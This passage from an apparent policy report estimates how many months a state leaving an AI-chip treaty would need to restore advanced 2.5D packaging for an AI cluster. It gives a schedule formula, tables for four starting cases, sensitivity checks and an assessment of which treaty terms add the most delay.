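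Processors could still be scarcer than Patel and colleagues thought. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese fabs in 2026. Epoch AI's total includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would need as much silicon as 1.2 million of those dies. If JP Morgan is right, SMIC's die production would limit the total before memory did.

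Packaging probably comes after both, though not by much. Epoch AI's 750,000 Ascends with HBM would need roughly 3,400 to 5,600 interposer wafers a month, depending on how many fit on each wafer. China's estimated capacity is about 8,000 a month, and Cambricon and other designers need some of that. If capacity is only 3,900 a month, the low estimate, packaging could have been the limit while Huawei still had foreign HBM to use, which might partly explain the brokerage's view. Epoch AI expects that HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave more packaging capacity idle.

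China is also adding capacity. Between May and July 2026, companies announced advanced-packaging projects worth about 40 billion yuan, according to All About Industries' *China Prepares for the Next Chip Shortage*. If a quarter of that money went to CoWoS-class lines at TSMC's estimated cost, it would add capacity for roughly 7,000 to 15,000 wafers a month.

Substrates are the least certain part because nobody has published a count of China's supply. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, describes increasingly intense competition for substrates among Huawei, other chip designers and packaging companies. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. SJ Semiconductor may have meant substrates when it described "core materials" as scarce.

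### The schedule formula

The time to package a cluster's chips is

T = max(B, D) + I + Q + G + 2

B is the time to prepare the building, and D is the delivery time for the essential machine that takes longest to arrive. The state can prepare the building while it waits for the machines, so only the longer of B and D counts. I is the time for installation, Q is the time for process trials and qualification, and G is the time from the start of production until the line has started enough wafers. The final two months are for packaging and testing the last wafers.

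G depends on how fast the line grows. If capacity rises by *r* wafers a month every month, it reaches *rm* after *m* months, and the line has started *rm*²/2 wafers in total. Setting that equal to the number of wafers needed, W, gives

G = √(2W ÷ r)

At r = 500, the 7,900 wafers for 100,000 packages take 5.6 months. The 9,900 wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips take 6.3.

By then the line would have capacity for about 3,150 wafers a month, and the state might not have enough machines for that. If it had machines for only 2,000 wafers a month, the line would stop growing after four months and the state would need about seven months in total, which is less than a month longer than without the limit.

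### Results for the four starting cases

The totals below are this report's own calculations. Each cell gives low, middle and high values, in months unless the row label gives another unit. The target is the central case of 9,900 wafers, and time is counted from when the state begins work.

| Input | 1. Running | 2. Idle but intact | 3. Removed, related plants left | 4. All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
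| Building (B) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 8 / 12 | 12 / 18 / 24 |
| Tools or spare parts (D) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 8 | 2 / 9 / 18 | 9 / 18 / 36 |
| Installation or servicing (I) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 6 |
| Trials and qualification (Q) | 0 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 / 11 | 4 / 7 / 11 |
| Growth rate (r), wafers a month each month | Fixed capacity | 2,000 / 1,000 / 500 | 500 / 250 / 100 | 200 / 150 / 100 |
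| Starting enough wafers (G) | 1.2 / 2.5 / 6.0 | 3.1 / 4.4 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 8.9 / 14.1 | 9.9 / 11.5 / 14.1 |
| Finishing the last wafers | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Total | 3 / 5 / 10 | 7 / 12 / 23 | 13 / 27 / 49 | 30 / 41 / 69 |

In case 1, the state already has capacity for 8,000, 4,000 or 1,650 wafers a month. The first figure is the central estimate for all of China, and the last is the capacity of a single small plant. The state may need a month or two to adjust the line to a new chip.

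The case 2 inputs are mostly judgement, because there is no good public example of a company restarting a 2.5D line that has sat idle for years. The growth rates are higher than in case 3 because the machines are already in place. The high column assumes that the state waits eight months for replacement parts.

For case 3, the middle building time comes from TSMC's converted display plant, and the nine months for tools comes from current delivery times in China. The low column assumes that the state moves machines from its HBM and bumping plants into an existing cleanroom, and that engineers who have made 2.5D packages before can use their old process. In the high column, a newcomer waits 18 months for its slowest machine and then grows about as slowly as SJ did. Staff shortages could contribute to such a delay. At an industry forum in Shanghai in March 2026, Chinese executives said that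 AI demand was straining the supply of equipment and workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*.

The building times for case 4 range from 12 to 24 months. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that CXMT builds its cleanrooms in 12 months, about half the usual time. The 36 months for tools is a guess for a state that has to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its own fabs and some to take apart and copy, and created a toolmaking company called SiCarrier.

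The low and high totals are more extreme than they look, because each assumes that every step goes well or every step goes badly.

### How much of the delay comes from packaging

A state with working fabs but no stockpile would need about 12 months to make the cluster's accelerators, even if a packaging line were ready. The central case requires about 278,000 processor dies and 1.1 million HBM stacks at 90% yield. Chinese fabs would need four months to make that many dies at the rate JP Morgan estimates for Huawei's supply. JP Morgan also allows eight months from starting a processor wafer to finishing the accelerator, including six in the fab, which brings the total to 12 months.

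Memory would take about as long. China would need nearly seven months to make the stacks at the rate Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, plus another five months to get from the first wafer to a finished chip, using Epoch AI's figure. Both calculations assume the government gives the cluster everything these plants make. If Downing is right about HBM, memory would take longer.

Packaging would then add nothing in case 1. In case 2 it would add nothing in the middle estimate and 11 months in the high one. In case 3 it would add 15 months in the middle estimate and about one month in the low one. In case 4 the state has also lost its fabs and memory plants, which would almost certainly take more than 41 months to rebuild, so packaging probably would not determine when it could make AI chips.

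A state with a stockpile of dies and memory would not have to wait for parts, so the totals in the table would be its entire wait for chips.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes the middle estimate for case 3.

| Change | Total months | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – |
| Cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents | 21 | −6 |
| Cluster of one million H100-equivalents | 46 | +19 |
| Assembly yield of 50% instead of 90% | 30 | +3 |
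| Company has made 2.5D packages and can use its old process | 23 | −4 |
| Company is new to 2.5D | 31 | +4 |
| Foreign tools unavailable, slowest substitute takes 18 months | 36 | +9 |
| Foreign tools unavailable, slowest substitute takes 36 months | 54 | +27 |
| Machines from other plants, building ready in 3 months | 21 | −6 |
| Building and tools ready before the clock starts | 18 | −9 |

The total time grows more slowly than the size of the cluster. A cluster ten times as large needs only about three times as long in production, because the line's capacity keeps growing. A very small cluster saves only six months, because the state still has to build the line and learn the process.

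Collecting machines in advance saves only one month if the building still takes eight months, so the state has to speed up both the machines and the building to save much time.

The effect of the notice period depends on what the state does during it. If the state does nothing until it is legally free, it finishes 39 months after announcing its withdrawal with 12 months' notice, or 31 months after with the four months' notice that Finke recommends. If it secretly prepares the building and collects tools during the notice period, but leaves everything else until afterwards, it finishes after 30 months with the longer notice and 27 months with the shorter one. The longer notice therefore gives other governments eight more months to respond if the state waits, but only three more if it prepares in secret.

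Public notice of withdrawal could also set off a rush to buy tools. According to Patel and colleagues, Japanese and Dutch export controls have often come six months after American ones, or not at all. Chinese companies have used such gaps to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List. A withdrawing state would have the same incentive, so members would need to freeze sales as soon as it gave notice, and preferably watch for unusual orders before then.

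Losing the best foreign tools might not stop the state. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make HBM by running older bonding machines at lower speeds, without adding much to its costs. A 2.5D line for one cluster needs so few bonders that it could probably use older, slower machines too.

### Which treaty terms add the most time

On the middle estimates, these terms would delay packaging by the following amounts:

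| Treaty term | Months added |
|---|---|
| Stop the packaging lines but leave the tools in place | 7 |
| Remove the tools as well | 15 more |
| Remove the related plants as well | 14 more |
| Embargo tools after withdrawal, if substitutes take 18 months | 9 |
| Ban 2.5D packaging for other products, so that engineers lose or never gain experience | up to 8 |
| Require 12 months' notice instead of 4 | 3–8 |

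Removing the tools looks like the most useful treaty term. It adds 15 months to packaging and delays the cluster by almost as much, whether or not the state has a stockpile. Removing the related plants adds nearly as much time to packaging but would damage the civilian chip industry.

Stopping the lines is probably easier to agree on, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible. But a state with no stockpile would need about 12 months to obtain parts anyway, and it could restart idle lines in that time.

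Limits on stockpiles are most useful where the packaging lines survive. In case 1, a state with enough dies and memory finishes in about five months, while a state without them takes 12. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets packaging lines keep running, so its tracking of processors and memory would slow a breakout more than its rules on packaging tools would.

HBM factories affect the estimate in two ways, because they supply both memory and machines. If the treaty kept a state from using those machines and the state had to wait nine months for new ones, the low estimate for case 3 would rise from 13 months to 19.

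### Objections to the estimates

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that additional chip-manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so some people will find all of these figures too short. The warning is true of fabs and of an industry that supplies the whole world, but a state in case 1 needs no new capacity, and the middle estimate for case 3 is already more than two years.

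A better reason to expect longer times is that delays tend to occur together. An embargo that holds up tools would also hold up spare parts, materials and installation help. The middle column is the sum of each step's middle value, as if the steps were unrelated, so the true midpoint is probably somewhat later, especially in cases 3 and 4.

In case 1, inspectors might notice the change within days, and other governments might act before the line finished. But three to five months is little time for sanctions to work, so stopping the line depends on whether those governments would use force. The 12-month estimate for case 2 is easier to dispute because it assumes that most of the staff come back and most of the machines still work. A plant that had been idle for ten years might be closer to case 3.

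The estimate for Case 3 could be too short or too long. SJ took five years to get from launching its packaging brand to passing 1,650 wafers a month, even though it could still buy many foreign tools. But TSMC expected its converted display plant, which is far larger than a single cluster needs, to produce its first packages after 16 months. A determined buyer can also get equipment quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of fabs went from buying almost no chip-making equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest customer two years later. The formula may also overstate the time because it adds the steps as if each had to finish before the next began. A state could run trials on a small pilot line while it prepared the main building, which might save several months.

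The low estimate of 30 months for case 4 assumes that someone will sell the state a full set of machines within nine months. That seems unlikely after a treaty has dismantled the state's whole chip industry.
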